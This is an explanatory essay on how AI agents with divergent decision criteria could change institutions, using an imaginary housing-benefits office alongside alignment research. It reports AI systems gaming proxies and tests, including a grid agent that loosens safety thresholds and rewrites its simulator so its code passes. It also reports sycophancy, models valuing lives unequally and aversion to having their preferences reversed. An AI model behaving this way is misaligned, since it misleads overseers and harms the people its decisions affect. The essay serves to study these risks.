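# How AI agents whose decision criteria differ from human values could change political and social institutions

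## What does it mean for an AI agent to decide by criteria that differ from human values?

For decades, public offices and private firms have used software to help them make decisions about people. A formula calculates a pension, or a statistical score estimates how likely a defendant is to reoffend, and an official does the rest of the work. An AI agent can do much more of it. It can read a claimant's file, look up missing information, write to the claimant, assess the reply and issue the decision. Perhaps nobody wrote down the criteria it uses, and they may not match what the people affected care about. If many offices and firms come to rely on such agents, the way a society distributes money, jobs and punishment could change without any legislature voting for it.

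An institution here means a lasting set of formal or informal rules that shapes how people deal with one another, together with the bodies that apply those rules. Examples include courts, benefits systems, labour markets and the customs of public debate. In *Governing AI Agents with Democratic ‘Algorithmic Institutions’*, Almeida, Filgueiras and Mendonça (2026) argue that AI agents are both institutions and actors, because they set the terms on which people interact and act within those terms. An agent that handles every benefits claim in a country and reads a rule harshly has in effect changed the rule for all claimants, whereas a clerk who reads it harshly affects only the claimants that clerk handles.

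### What an agent is, and where its behaviour comes from

The word "agent" has no settled meaning. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) traces the confusion to the 1970s and shows that the leading companies still define the term differently. OpenAI describes agents as "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", while Anthropic stresses that the model directs its own processes and tool use. Lassiter and Bent prefer to grade systems by how far they interact with their environment, learn, work without guidance, pursue goals and stay coherent over time. A rough definition is enough for questions about institutions. An AI agent is an AI system, today usually built on a large language model, that takes a series of actions towards a goal with little human direction. It acts through tools such as a web search, a database query or an email account.

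Korinek and Balwit (2022), in *Aligned with Whom?*, call something an agent whenever it is useful to describe it as pursuing goals. Having a goal in this sense need not imply having a mind, and firms and governments also count as agents.

A language model gets its behaviour in two stages of training. In pre-training, the developer runs an enormous body of text through the model and adjusts billions of internal numbers until it predicts the next word well. The resulting model can continue almost any text in almost any voice, but it makes a poor assistant. In post-training, people or other models rate its answers, and the developer adjusts the numbers again to make highly rated answers more likely. Where a computer can check the result, such as by running a program's tests, the check supplies the reward. According to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, a news summary of that year's International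 AI Safety Report, efforts to improve models increasingly focus on post-training.

No one in this process has to write down how the model should choose between two families who both need the last emergency payment. Developers do publish principles and train towards them, but the model's adjusted numbers determine the choice in each case. The term "decision criterion" therefore means whatever in practice makes an agent choose one option over another, whether or not anyone wrote it down. Korinek and Balwit point out that goals and actions are two descriptions of the same thing, since someone who knew an agent's goals completely could work out its actions, and someone who watches its actions can infer its goals. With language models, observers mostly have to start from the actions. The inference can fail if those actions fit no consistent set of preferences. Korinek and Balwit note that this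 may be true of human behaviour, and it could well be true of a model that learned from human text.

### Delegation by degrees

A principal is the person or body an agent acts for. Delegation means handing the agent a decision, and it ranges from asking for advice to letting the agent act without review. Engineers had scales for degrees of delegation long before language models. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces these scales to the ten levels that Sheridan and Verplank drew up for operating undersea equipment remotely. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) uses five levels, each named after the role left to the human user.

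A caseworker at an imaginary benefits office, which pays a housing allowance to people on low incomes, could have any of the five roles. As an operator, she runs the case herself and occasionally asks the agent for a summary of a tenancy agreement. As a collaborator, she shares the work with the agent and can take back any part she dislikes. As a consultant, she gives her opinion while the agent runs the case. As an approver, she hears from the agent only when it is stuck or when a decision is serious enough to need her signature. As an observer, she can only read the log and press an emergency off-switch.

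Feng and colleagues treat an agent's level of autonomy as a design decision, separate from how capable the agent is. A very capable agent can still stop and ask before every step. But the level in practice can differ from the intended level. They list "meaningless rubber stamping" as an open problem for approvers. For example, a caseworker who must sign three hundred decisions before five o'clock has little time to review each one and becomes an observer in practice.

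The office also can't avoid the problem by giving the agent no discretion. Korinek and Balwit, following Max Weber, observe that delegation is useful only when the agent has some discretion, which for an official means the freedom to judge how, or whether, a rule applies to a particular case. That freedom also allows an agent with a bad criterion to do damage.

### Whose values?

Divergence is a difference between an agent's decision criteria and what the people affected value, large enough to change decisions. This definition is complicated by the fact that people value different things. A forum post, *AI alignment with humans… but with which humans?* (2022), argues that if humans are not aligned with each other, an AI system will struggle to be aligned with humans in general. ("Alignment" is the field's word for getting AI systems to pursue what people want.) *The Ethics of Advanced AI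 Assistants* (2024) similarly describes society as "not a monolith". Around the housing office alone, tenants want quick and generous decisions, taxpayers want low spending, landlords want their rent, and caseworkers want to finish work on time.

Because of this disagreement, the concept of divergence applies to fewer decisions, but it still applies to some. Korinek and Balwit concede that nobody can construct a complete ranking of outcomes for society, so they use a partial one, which orders some pairs of outcomes and leaves others open. For example, tenants and taxpayers may never agree on the size of the allowance, but hardly any of them want the office to reject a valid claim because the claimant spells badly. Divergence is clearest in cases like the misspelt claim. Where people disagree, calling an agent's choice divergent mostly means siding with one group over another.

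A second complication is that institutions already disappoint people. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) rests much of its argument on the claim that economies and states are "fairly aligned" with human preferences, but specifies in a footnote that this does not mean completely or in every instance. A guide from the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, also titled *Gradual disempowerment*, mentions wars and pollution as things societies produce against the interests of many of their members. On a smaller scale, caseworkers get tired, hold grudges, misread files and go easier on people who remind them of their own families.

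So the useful comparison is with human decision-makers as they are. An agent could fall well short of anyone's ideal of fair administration and still treat claimants better than the office's staff did. Anyone arguing against using the agent therefore has to show that it makes more frequent or more serious errors than the staff, or errors that are harder to correct.

### Four kinds of divergence

Suppose the housing office lets its agent decide most claims and has a caseworker sign the unusual ones. The agent's criteria could differ from what people want in at least four ways, which call for different responses.

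An AI agent might pursue a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what the office wants. Suppose a manager wants claims settled promptly and correctly, but scores the agent on files closed per week because promptness is easy to count. The agent starts asking every claimant for a signed statement from their landlord, due within seven days. Many landlords never reply, so the files lapse and count as closed. The agent's score rises, but claimants would not consider this prompt service, and neither would the manager if she read a few of the files.

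Even when the manager measures the right thing, training can leave the agent with preferences that nobody chose and that skew its decisions. The office keeps a small hardship fund and lets the agent decide the awards. Two tenants apply with the same rent, income and arrears. One writes fluent official prose and the other writes short, misspelt lines. Over hundreds of such pairs, the agent pays the fluent writers more often. No instruction mentions style, and nobody could find the preference in the office's documents. Korinek and Balwit describe a similar failure in a hiring system. Its developer removes race from the data to avoid bias, but the system infers race from names, addresses and schools.

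An agent can also serve its principal faithfully while harming the public. The ministry above the office has to cut spending and knows that few claimants appeal, so it instructs the agent to refuse any doubtful claim if the claimant seems unlikely to challenge the decision. The agent always complies. Korinek and Balwit distinguish "direct alignment", in which a system pursues its operator's goals, from "social alignment", in which it takes account of everyone it affects. Their example is a social network whose recommendation system holds users' attention as intended but also deepens political polarisation. Divergence from human values is harder to judge when the operator is a ministry, because an elected government also represents the public. If parliament lowers the income limit, an agent that applies the new limit has not diverged from human values just because claimants dislike it, but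 it has if it refuses people who meet the limit because they are unlikely to complain.

The hardest agent to judge is one that applies a defensible rule without the exceptions a person would make. For example, a rule might require tenants to report a change of rent within thirty days. If a tenant reports it on day thirty-two, after spending the previous week in intensive care, the agent refuses the claim. Many caseworkers would have quietly written "day thirty" on the form. The agent's strictness is defensible because it treats everyone alike, whereas caseworkers bend rules more readily for people they like, and a deadline has little force if any good excuse can extend it. Even so, few people would defend refusing this tenant's claim.

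Korinek and Balwit divide delegation into three steps, which help to distinguish these failures. The principal works out what she wants, she conveys it to the agent, and the agent turns it into actions. Missing exceptions are largely a failure to work out the goal, because people weigh many aims half-consciously, and nobody at the office could have listed in advance every excuse it would accept. A proxy is a failure to convey the goal, and preferences from training enter when the agent turns the goal into actions. When a ministry uses an agent against its own claimants, all three steps succeed. Better engineering would only make the agent serve the ministry more effectively, so this problem belongs to law and politics. The match between steps and failures is rough, and real cases will mix them. For example, a ministry might score an agent on closed files precisely because it would not mind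 if some claims lapsed.

### How the concern differs from a takeover, and where it came from

All of this can happen without an AI system that plots, and the housing agent is not trying to harm or control anyone. In the familiar picture of AI catastrophe, by contrast, a system deceives its makers and then quickly seizes control. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) says that gradual loss of control differs because it has no single culprit or defining moment and grows out of many systems that people have built deep into society. In 80,000 Hours' account of gradual loss of control, the systems simply follow human directions.

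The mathematician Norbert Wiener had seen draughts programs learn, within 10 to 20 hours, to beat the people who programmed them. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) asked what would happen if a machine learned to fight a war from a war game. It would learn to win by the game's scoring rules, and if those rules did not match what the country wanted, it might win on points even though the country did not survive. He also described a bottle factory set to maximum productivity, whose owner goes bankrupt with a huge stock of unsaleable bottles before he learns that he should have stopped six months earlier. Wiener's advice was to make sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire". He also worried that, because machines act faster than people can understand what the machines are doing, human criticism might arrive long after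 it could have helped.

Wiener mostly had one machine and one owner in mind. In *What failure looks like*, Paul Christiano (2019) applied the idea to a whole society. He argued that machine learning helps people much more with goals they can measure, such as fewer reported crimes, than with goals they cannot, such as less crime. Companies, police forces and legislatures would therefore drift towards the measurable goals. He expected the drift to be hard to recognise because its early stages would resemble ordinary corporate lobbying or bureaucratic self-interest, and reasonable people would disagree about whether anything new was happening.

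Christiano's post also shows that slow change and sudden takeover are hard to separate. Its second half describes AI systems that seek influence for themselves, leading to an abrupt collapse of human control. When the researcher Carl Shulman complained in the comments that readers would overlook the robot armies at the end of the story, Christiano agreed that a takeover would probably follow soon after things went wrong. He had focused on the earlier period because he thought people could still do something then.

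Kulveit and colleagues gave the slow version its current name, gradual disempowerment. This is the hypothesis that people lose influence over the economy, culture and the state step by step as AI replaces their participation. They think the process could end in an existential catastrophe, but someone can accept that agents might change institutions without expecting that ending. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of the gradual scenarios, notes that they share the assumption that AI will keep improving without interruption. Even if the housing office's agent never improved, it could still close claims that should have stayed open, provided it decided enough files with little enough review.

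## Why would an agent's criteria come apart from what people value?

The imaginary housing office scored its agent on files closed, and the agent closed files that should have stayed open. A manager who read a few of them could correct that mistake. The theoretical worry is that she would always have more such mistakes to correct, because any objective an office can give an agent leaves out or distorts something, and that the omissions do more harm as agents get better at their work. There are proofs of parts of this argument, but their assumptions only partly fit a real office.

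### What an omission costs

Suppose the office cares about quick decisions, correct payments, and help for claimants whose circumstances don't fit the form. It has 12 units of effort to divide among them. A simple formula for the value of its work is ln x₁ + ln x₂ + ln x₃, where x₁, x₂ and x₃ are the effort spent on speed, correctness and awkward cases, and ln is the natural logarithm, which gives each diminishing returns. Nobody has a good measure of help with awkward cases, so the manager scores the agent on ln x₁ + ln x₂ alone. Before the agent arrived, staff spent half their effort on awkward cases. The agent starts moving that effort to speed and correctness, which count towards its score.

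| Effort on speed, correctness, awkward cases | Agent's score | Value of the office's work |
|---|---|---|
| 3, 3, 6 | 2.20 | 3.99 |
| 4, 4, 4 | 2.77 | 4.16 |
| 5, 5, 2 | 3.22 | 3.91 |
| 5.95, 5.95, 0.1 | 3.57 | 1.26 |

At first the agent does some good, because the staff had been putting too much into awkward cases. Shifts past the equal split do harm, and once awkward cases get less than about 2.3 units, the office is worse off than before the agent. The score rises throughout. The last step in the table raises the score by 0.35 and lowers the value by 2.65. The value can fall further, to −3.32 when awkward cases get only 0.001 units. If the staff had started from the equal split, the agent would have done harm from its first move.

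Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) proved a general version of this in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*. In their model, a person cares about a set of attributes of the world and prefers more of each. Resources are limited, so once they are fully used, more of one attribute means less of another. The person can give a robot an objective that covers only some of the attributes, and the robot keeps raising that objective towards the highest level the world allows.

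If the process settles down, every omitted attribute ends at its lowest possible level, since otherwise the robot could still take a little more from it. That need not be a disaster if the lowest level is tolerable. For disaster, the model needs two further conditions. Pushing the world far enough in any direction must make it either impossible or bad, which diminishing returns will usually ensure. And at least one omitted attribute must be able to fall very far. Then, for any level of utility one cares to name, the robot eventually leaves the person below it. This holds whichever attributes the person picks and however the robot goes about its work. (Effort in the office cannot drop below zero, but the logarithm falls without limit as effort approaches zero, which has the same effect.)

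Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the result with a system that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community, but they score the system only on the first two. Total value rises, levels off and then drops. The same happens with every other pair they could have scored.

Reviewers for NeurIPS, the machine-learning conference that accepted the paper, questioned how far the result applies to real settings (*Consequences of Misaligned AI Meta Review*, 2020). Their doubt is reasonable. The law limits how far a real housing office can neglect its work, because claimants have a right of appeal and a judge can order the office to hear them. If the enforced minimum is high enough, the loss is no longer unlimited, but whatever the objective omits still falls to the minimum that law or custom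 will enforce. That is still a large change for an institution, because much of what people value in officials goes beyond what the law requires. For example, the caseworker who wrote "day thirty" for the tenant in intensive care had no duty to do so.

### Does a more capable agent make it worse?

In the table, harm comes from pushing further in the same direction. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) study the effect of pushing further without assuming a tidy list of attributes. They consider objectives that depend only on outcomes, not on how the agent brought them about. They ask how much information about people's real preferences such an objective must contain before a highly capable agent can safely pursue it.

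Their answer is a lower bound that multiplies roughly the information needed to pick out one safe outcome by the number of safe outcomes the designer has to list. The designer has to list fallbacks because any one outcome may turn out to be unattainable. If a capable agent could bring about any given outcome in only one environment out of a million, the list needs about a million entries. An agent that acts at random is harmless under the same conditions, because serious damage takes skill. Their example is a coding agent that runs an electricity grid and earns reward for fewer outages and for passing simulated safety tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the thresholds that trigger them, then rewrites the simulator so that its code still passes.

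The bound depends heavily on how much an agent can generalise. The main theorem treats the value of each outcome as independent of every other, so an agent that learns one blackout is bad learns nothing about the next. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge this and prove a second version, in which outcomes fall into groups of equal value. They still expect a huge number of fallbacks, because they assume that either all the outcomes in a group are attainable or none are. That assumption seems doubtful for broad groups. "The tenant keeps her home" covers countless outcomes, and a capable agent can nearly always reach one of them. In that case the second factor shrinks to about one and the bound becomes much weaker.

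The same paper contains a more encouraging theorem, called Goldilocks' Law. Under a mild condition, some objective and some limited degree of optimisation will leave the designer better off than having no agent, however little information she can convey. The rise from 3.99 to 4.16 is an example. Developers already limit optimisation by keeping a model close to its pre-trained version or by stopping training early. Marklund and colleagues also concede that most known cases of reward hacking, where an agent exploits a flaw in its objective, have been benign. But limiting the agent also limits what it can do for the office, and nobody knows in advance how much optimisation is best.

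A small error in an objective may be enough to cause trouble. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes an agent that gets a large reward for reaching a goal but then has to spend a very long time in an ordinary state. An intermediate state on the way to the goal is worth nothing in itself. If the designer mistakenly assigns that state a twentieth of the large reward, the agent's best policy is to stay there forever, because the small, steady reward adds up to more than the large, rare one. A housing agent that got a small reward for every interview might keep interviewing claimants and never decide their claims. The theorem covers one constructed example, so it shows that slight errors can be ruinous but not how often they are.

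### Why nobody writes the whole objective down

The manager could add awkward cases to the score, but economists and lawyers know from contracts that this remedy has limits. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compares an agent's reward to the contract between a principal and someone she hires. A complete contract would specify the reward for every action in every circumstance, and almost no contract does. An agreement to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200 looks complete, but it doesn't specify what happens if a hurricane destroys the crop or the peas arrive rotten.

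People who draft contracts cannot imagine every circumstance, and covering those they can takes time and money. They omit some terms because no court could verify whether the parties had kept them. They also leave gaps on purpose when they expect to know more later. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield find a counterpart in reward design to each of these reasons for gaps in contracts, and conclude that misspecified rewards are "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable".

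Adding measures can also backfire. A school that pays teachers by test results gets more test practice and less teaching of whatever the test misses. A garage that pays mechanics for each completed repair tempts them to mislead customers about what needs repairing. The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom concluded that an employer should sometimes reward the measurable task less strongly than she could, so that the unmeasurable one still gets done. For the housing office, this could mean accepting slower work than the agent could easily deliver.

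Human workers fail in these ways too, so incomplete objectives aren't unique to AI. But law and custom fill the gaps in a human worker's contract. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield describe a robot that learned to carry boxes across an empty room. When someone later puts a vase in its path, the robot knocks the vase over, because its reward depends only on carrying boxes. A person hired on the same terms would walk around the vase. Her contract doesn't mention vases either, but she knows she could lose her job or her reputation for breaking one, and she would feel ashamed.

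A rule against breaking things would not give the robot the worker's understanding. The boxes might hold equipment that trauma patients urgently need, in which case breaking the vase would not matter. Or the vase might be sacred, and the patients might believe that breaking it would ruin their recovery. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield therefore think an agent must be able to consult a community's norms as new cases arise, much as the worker does.

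### Learning what raters approve of

Developers of language models avoid some of this problem by not writing the objective themselves. They use the ratings from post-training to fit a reward model, a second program that scores answers by how likely raters are to prefer them, and they train the language model towards high scores. The score measures approval, and people sometimes approve of the wrong thing. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) describes an analysis of existing ratings in which Sharma and colleagues found that raters tended to prefer answers that matched the user's views. A model trained on such ratings can learn to flatter users, which researchers call sycophancy.

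*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) shows that training can increase or reduce flattery, depending on which answers the raters prefer. In its idealised account, training multiplies the probability of each answer by e^(βr), where r is the answer's score and β is the strength of the training, and then rescales the results so that they add up to one. Suppose a caseworker tells the agent that a claimant is obviously lying, but the file shows otherwise. Before this training, the model agrees with the caseworker 30% of the time. If every agreeing answer scores one point more than every correction, training with β = 1 raises agreement to 54%, and β = 3 raises it to 90%. If agreeing answers score one point less, β = 1 cuts agreement to 14%.

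Shapira and colleagues tested whether publicly available reward models score replies higher for agreeing with a user's error or for correcting it. They took factual questions and added either a hint from the user towards a wrong answer or a challenge such as "Are you sure?". For each question, they had a model write 64 replies that went along with the error and 64 that corrected it. The agreeing replies had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the questions. The team then simulated stronger optimisation by drawing larger numbers of replies and keeping the one with the best score. Flattery increased on the questions where agreeing replies had the higher average score and fell on the rest.

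So raters favoured the truth more often than not, which counts against the idea that human feedback reliably corrupts a model. But these questions had known answers that a rater could check. A rater often can't check whether a claimant is lying, and one who shares the caseworker's suspicion may reward the model for sharing it too. Shapira and colleagues propose lowering a reply's score whenever it endorses a user's false belief. They admit that this needs a reliable detector of agreement, and that a model under strong training may learn to exploit the detector's mistakes.

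### Goals that fit only the training cases

An agent can also learn the wrong goal when the reward was right in every case it trained on. This is called goal misgeneralisation, and it means the agent stays competent in new situations but pursues something its designers did not intend. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) traces it to training in which the intended goal and a proxy rarely conflict. If they conflict in one case out of a thousand, an agent that follows the proxy still gets nearly all the available reward, so training does little to remove the error. The paper's remedy, which has shown promising early results, is to search for situations where the agent falls furthest short of the best possible result and train on those.

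*Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) describes a model trained on restaurant reviews that were filtered so that all the positive ones mentioned ambiance and none of the negative ones did. The model learned to predict a positive review whenever ambiance came up, instead of judging whether the reviewer liked the restaurant. *Spurious Tool Use* (2026) reports something similar in language-model agents that are rewarded only for a correct final answer. Because nobody checks when such an agent decides to use a tool, it can learn to use one in response to an irrelevant cue. In the housing office, if every invalid claim in the training files happened to lack a landlord's letter, an agent could learn to refuse claims without letters. Its decisions would all appear correct until a valid claim arrived without one.

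Agents trained to find particular targets can also acquire something like a ranking of things nobody trained them to rank, so their behaviour outside training can be mostly orderly. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 small agents to find an object of a certain shape and colour in a maze. Some agents had a single target, and others had to find one target and then another. Brown and Young then offered each agent pairs of objects, most of which it had never trained on, and recorded which object it went to first. They used some of each agent's choices to give every object a score, and the scores predicted the agent's usual preference in about 90% of the remaining pairs.

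An agent that had first learned to seek one shape also went on valuing it after a second round of training with a different target. When the two targets shared a feature, the agent valued that feature more and learned less about whatever was new. Reversing the order of training could leave it with quite different preferences. Developers of language models also train in stages, and if their models behave like this, a late round of correction may mask an earlier preference without removing it. It is very uncertain whether they do, because the experiment used small image-reading networks in an eight-by-eight maze. Somewhat reassuringly, Brown and Young could predict many of the unintended preferences from the training history alone, using a model with only a few parameters.

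### Whose values would a perfect learner follow?

Better training could in principle fix all of these errors, but tenants, taxpayers and caseworkers would still disagree. Suppose the office saves some money. It can hire staff to speed up decisions, add the money to the hardship fund, or return it to the treasury. Tenants prefer the fund, then speed, then the treasury. Taxpayers prefer the treasury, then the fund, then speed. Caseworkers prefer speed, then the treasury, then the fund. If each group has one vote, the fund beats speed, speed beats the treasury, and the treasury beats the fund, each by two to one. Every option loses to another, so an agent that knew everyone's preferences exactly would still need some other basis for choosing.

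The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that this problem extends beyond majority voting. He looked for a rule that turns any set of individual rankings into one group ranking. If everyone prefers one option to another, the group should too. The group's choice between two options should depend only on how people rank those two, and no single person should always get her way. With three or more options, no rule meets all of these conditions. One way out is to measure how strongly people feel as well as how they rank the options, but then someone has to decide how a tenant's relief compares with a taxpayer's savings. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield apply this to AI, arguing that any coherent account of what is good for society requires a collective judgement about which values to pursue, and that some people's values will lose.

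Researchers in social choice, the study of how groups combine individual preferences, have begun to ask whose ratings should count in training AI systems and how to combine them. The usual training method already combines ratings in a way that few people would have chosen deliberately. Suppose 60% of raters prefer a strict letter to late claimants and 40% prefer a lenient one, and the model initially writes both equally often. In the formula that Shapira and colleagues use, where a higher β means harder optimisation for the ratings, training with β = 1 makes the letter strict 60% of the time. With β = 5 it is strict 88% of the time, and with β = 10, 98%. Hard optimisation therefore makes the agent follow the majority almost every time, even though the raters are divided. A majority vote on a single policy would also impose the majority's preference on everyone, but it would do so publicly,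 and the minority would know it had lost.

Arrow's theorem matters for contested questions, where a more accurate model of human values would describe the disagreement better without resolving it. It doesn't matter for the misspelt claim, where nearly everyone agrees.

### What reading and revision can repair

Unlike the robot with the boxes, which had no information about vases, a language model has been trained on many accounts of broken vases and how their owners reacted. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield thought in 2018 that building a community's particular norms into an agent was as hopeless as writing a complete contract, but pre-training on human text has since achieved a good part of this. Pre-training also weakens the theorem of Marklund and colleagues, since an agent that understands why one outcome is bad can recognise thousands of others like it. This is probably the best reason to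 expect less divergence than the older theory suggests.

But an agent can know what people value without deciding by it. In the flattery experiment, the same model could write both the correction and the flattering reply when told to, yet the reward still favoured flattery on about a third of the questions, so ignorance was not the problem. Finding out how today's models choose requires testing them.

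When tests reveal a bad criterion, developers may find it easier to fix in a model than in a workforce. *AI Behavioral Science* (2026), a research agenda by social and computer scientists, points out that prompts and further training can steer an AI system's behaviour, while human behaviour is hard to alter. If an office's agent favours fluent writers, the office can retrain one model, but correcting the same habit in caseworkers would mean persuading hundreds of people, many of whom would deny having it. However, the agenda warns that any objective a researcher infers from a model's choices holds only for the kinds of situation she tested. A fix that works on hardship awards may therefore not carry over to evictions.

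Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's disastrous result also depends on the objective staying fixed. They then consider a person who can change the objective, or switch the robot off, at regular intervals. This alone does not guarantee a good outcome, because in the worst case the robot could destroy a great deal of something the objective omits, for a tiny gain in its score, before anyone reacts. They therefore also assume that the robot wastes nothing, so it takes from the omitted attributes only what it needs to raise the scored ones. The person scores whichever attributes matter most at the margin and updates the list as conditions change. Every step is then an improvement, provided the robot moves slowly enough between updates and does not interfere with them.

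In the housing office, the value of one more unit of effort on any task is 1 divided by the effort already there. At (3, 3, 6), an extra unit is worth about 0.33 for speed or correctness and 0.17 for awkward cases, so the manager is right to score speed and correctness. At (4, 4, 4), all three values are equal and she should stop. If she notices only at (5, 5, 2), an extra unit is worth 0.2 for speed and 0.5 for awkward cases, so she should start scoring awkward cases at once. The paper's other remedy is to forbid the agent from changing anything the objective omits. With awkward cases frozen at 6 units, the agent can do neither harm nor good, because (3, 3) is already the best split of the remaining effort. In theory, combining the two remedies reaches the best outcome if the agent trades effort only between the most and least valuable uses at each step and leaves everything else alone.

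Disaster is therefore no longer certain once the objective can be revised, but the objective is still incomplete and resources are still scarce. Marklund and colleagues also leave open when continual updating would prevent the catastrophes in their model. Competition between offices or firms may make it hard to keep an agent slow. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell limit only what the person can write into the objective, and assume she sees the whole state of the world each time she revises it. The housing manager, however, left awkward cases out of the score because she had no good way to measure them, so she may not know that they have fallen from 6 units to 2.

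## What do tests show about the criteria today's models apply?

A manager who can't see what her agent neglects could at least test the model before giving it any files. She might ask which outcomes it prefers, or give it realistic work and infer its criteria from what it does. Economists call what people report about themselves their stated preferences, and what their choices imply their revealed preferences. The two often differ. Researchers have tried both approaches on language models and found similar gaps, and they disagree about how well a model's answers to hypothetical questions predict its conduct. (To say that a model "prefers" something means here only that it tends to choose it.)

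### Ranking 500 outcomes

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked models hypothetical questions based on 500 short descriptions of possible events. In some, the model receives a kayak or $500,000. In others, global poverty falls by 10%, an asteroid devastates the Earth, or Japan grants citizenship to some AI systems. Each question paired two events, asked which implied state of the world the model would prefer, and allowed only "A" or "B" as an answer. The team tested 18 open and five proprietary models, and swapped the order of the options to cancel out any habit of picking the first one. Since 500 events make 124,750 pairs, the team did not ask about all of them but used a program to repeatedly select pairs whose order was still unclear.

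A model may answer the same question differently on different tries, so the raw data are percentages. To turn them into a ranking, Mazeika and colleagues used a Thurstonian model, which treats the value of each outcome x as a random draw from a bell curve with mean μ_x and variance σ_x². The chance that the language model picks x over y is then

P(x ≻ y) = Φ((μ_x − μ_y) / √(σ_x² + σ_y²))

where Φ, the cumulative normal distribution, turns any number into a probability. It turns 0 into 50%, 1 into 84% and 2 into 98%. If the fall in poverty has a mean of 2, the kayak has a mean of 1 and both variances are 0.5, the model should choose the fall in poverty 84% of the time. A computer adjusts the means and variances until the predicted percentages come as close as possible to the observed ones. If they never come close, no single ranking describes the model's choices.

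The larger models' preferences came close to an orderly ranking. A ranking is disorderly if it contains cycles, such as preferring a kayak to a coffee mug, the mug to a parrot, and the parrot to the kayak. Choosing between each pair by coin toss would produce cycles in a quarter of all groups of three, but the largest models produced them in less than 1%. Models that scored higher on a standard test of general knowledge had fewer cycles and firmer preferences. The rankings of GPT-4o and its smaller version also barely changed when the team translated the questions into six other languages, added typing errors, relabelled the options or put a long programming task before the questions.

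The team also tested whether the rankings carried over to open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire. The largest models named their highest-ranked option more than 60% of the time. This is some evidence that the rankings reflect more than a habit of answering A-or-B questions, although the museum fire was also a hypothetical scenario.

### What the rankings contained

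The more capable two models were, the more similar their rankings tended to be, even when the models came from different developers. Mazeika and colleagues suspect this is because developers train on much of the same text. If so, a housing office that switches suppliers to get rid of a bad criterion may find much the same criterion in the new product.

The team also had the models choose between 150 proposals for American policy, such as abolishing the federal death penalty, and found that the rankings differed mainly along a left-right axis. The models were close together on this axis, which matched earlier reports that their answers lean left. For comparison, the team asked one of the models to imitate the choices of American politicians. Because the politicians' positions are that model's guesses, the results are better evidence that the models resemble each other than of how close they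 are to any party.

Some preferences improved as models became more capable. Mazeika and colleagues labelled each outcome by how much power it would give an AI system and whether that power was coercive. More capable models tended to rank coercive power lower (the correlation between test scores and the preference for it was −0.52), although a few still ranked it fairly high. The preference for non-coercive power rose slightly. Less reassuringly, more capable models were more averse to futures in which someone had reversed their current preferences, though the researchers caution that this does not show that today's models resist retraining. The researchers also had some success in retraining one small model to match the choices of a simulated citizens' assembly.

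The findings that attracted the most concern were about how models value different people. In choices between numbers of lives, GPT-4o treated roughly ten American lives as equal to one Japanese life. It valued Pakistani lives above Chinese lives and Chinese lives above American lives, and it would trade about ten Christian lives for one atheist's. It also valued its own well-being above that of a middle-class American. According to Mazeika and colleagues, the same model may deny having any such preference when asked directly.

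### How a skewed exchange rate affects decisions

An exchange rate is the number of units of one good that a model treats as equal in value to one unit of another. To calculate it, Mazeika and colleagues fitted a curve to the model's choices for each group of people:

U(N) = a ln N + b

Here N is the number of lives, a measures how quickly value rises with N, and b is the value of a single life, since ln 1 = 0. Suppose a = 1 for both American and Japanese lives, and b is 2.3 higher for Japanese lives. Then N American lives are worth as much as one Japanese life when ln N = 2.3, so N = e^2.3, or about 10. Because a is the same for both, the rate is the same at every scale, so 1,000 American lives are worth about 100 Japanese lives.

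When a differs between two groups, there is no single exchange rate between their lives. If a were 1.2 for Americans and 1 for the Japanese, one Japanese life would be worth 6.8 American lives, but 1,000 Japanese lives would be worth only about 2,150 American lives, or 2.2 each. A headline figure such as ten to one can therefore depend on how many lives the question mentions.

How the rate affects a decision depends on whether the agent can divide what it hands out. Suppose an aid agency uses an agent with the first pair of curves, and the agency's only aircraft can rescue either nine Americans or one Japanese person. The agent values the nine American lives at ln 9, or about 2.2, and the Japanese life at 2.3, so it rescues the Japanese person and lets the nine Americans die.

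Now suppose the agency has 100 doses of a medicine, each of which saves one life, and the agent adds up the value of the lives saved in both groups. It tries to make this total as large as possible:

ln N_US + ln N_J + 2.3

The 2.3 is the same however the agent divides the doses, so it does not affect the decision. As with the housing office's units of effort, each extra dose adds less the more a group already has, so an equal split gives the highest total. That total is 10.1, compared with 9.1 for 90 doses to the Japanese and 10 to the Americans. The same agent that sacrificed nine Americans for one Japanese person therefore divides the medicine equally. With the second pair of curves it would even favour the Americans, by about 55 doses to 45, because the split depends only on a, not on b.

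This calculation assumes that the agent adds the two curves together, which a forced choice between two outcomes cannot establish. An agent that counted each Japanese life as ten American lives would have the same exchange rate but would give all 100 doses to the Japanese patients. A skewed exchange rate therefore doesn't necessarily skew a budget, and only testing the agent on budgets would show whether it does.

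Skewed exchange rates matter most in decisions that cannot be divided, and public bodies make many of these. The housing office can share out its hardship fund, but it can give a vacant flat to only one family, just as an employer can give a job to only one applicant. Whatever the rate between groups, the curve itself also conflicts with many people's belief that every life counts equally, because it gives the same extra value to saving ten people instead of one as to saving 1,000 instead of 100.

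The ten-to-one rate may not measure how much the model values people. The question covers what the news implies about the world, so a model might treat the recovery of patients in a poor country as a sign that medicine there was improving. The model also has to answer with a single letter, which leaves no room to weigh the options, whereas an official's agent would usually have a file to read and a decision to explain.

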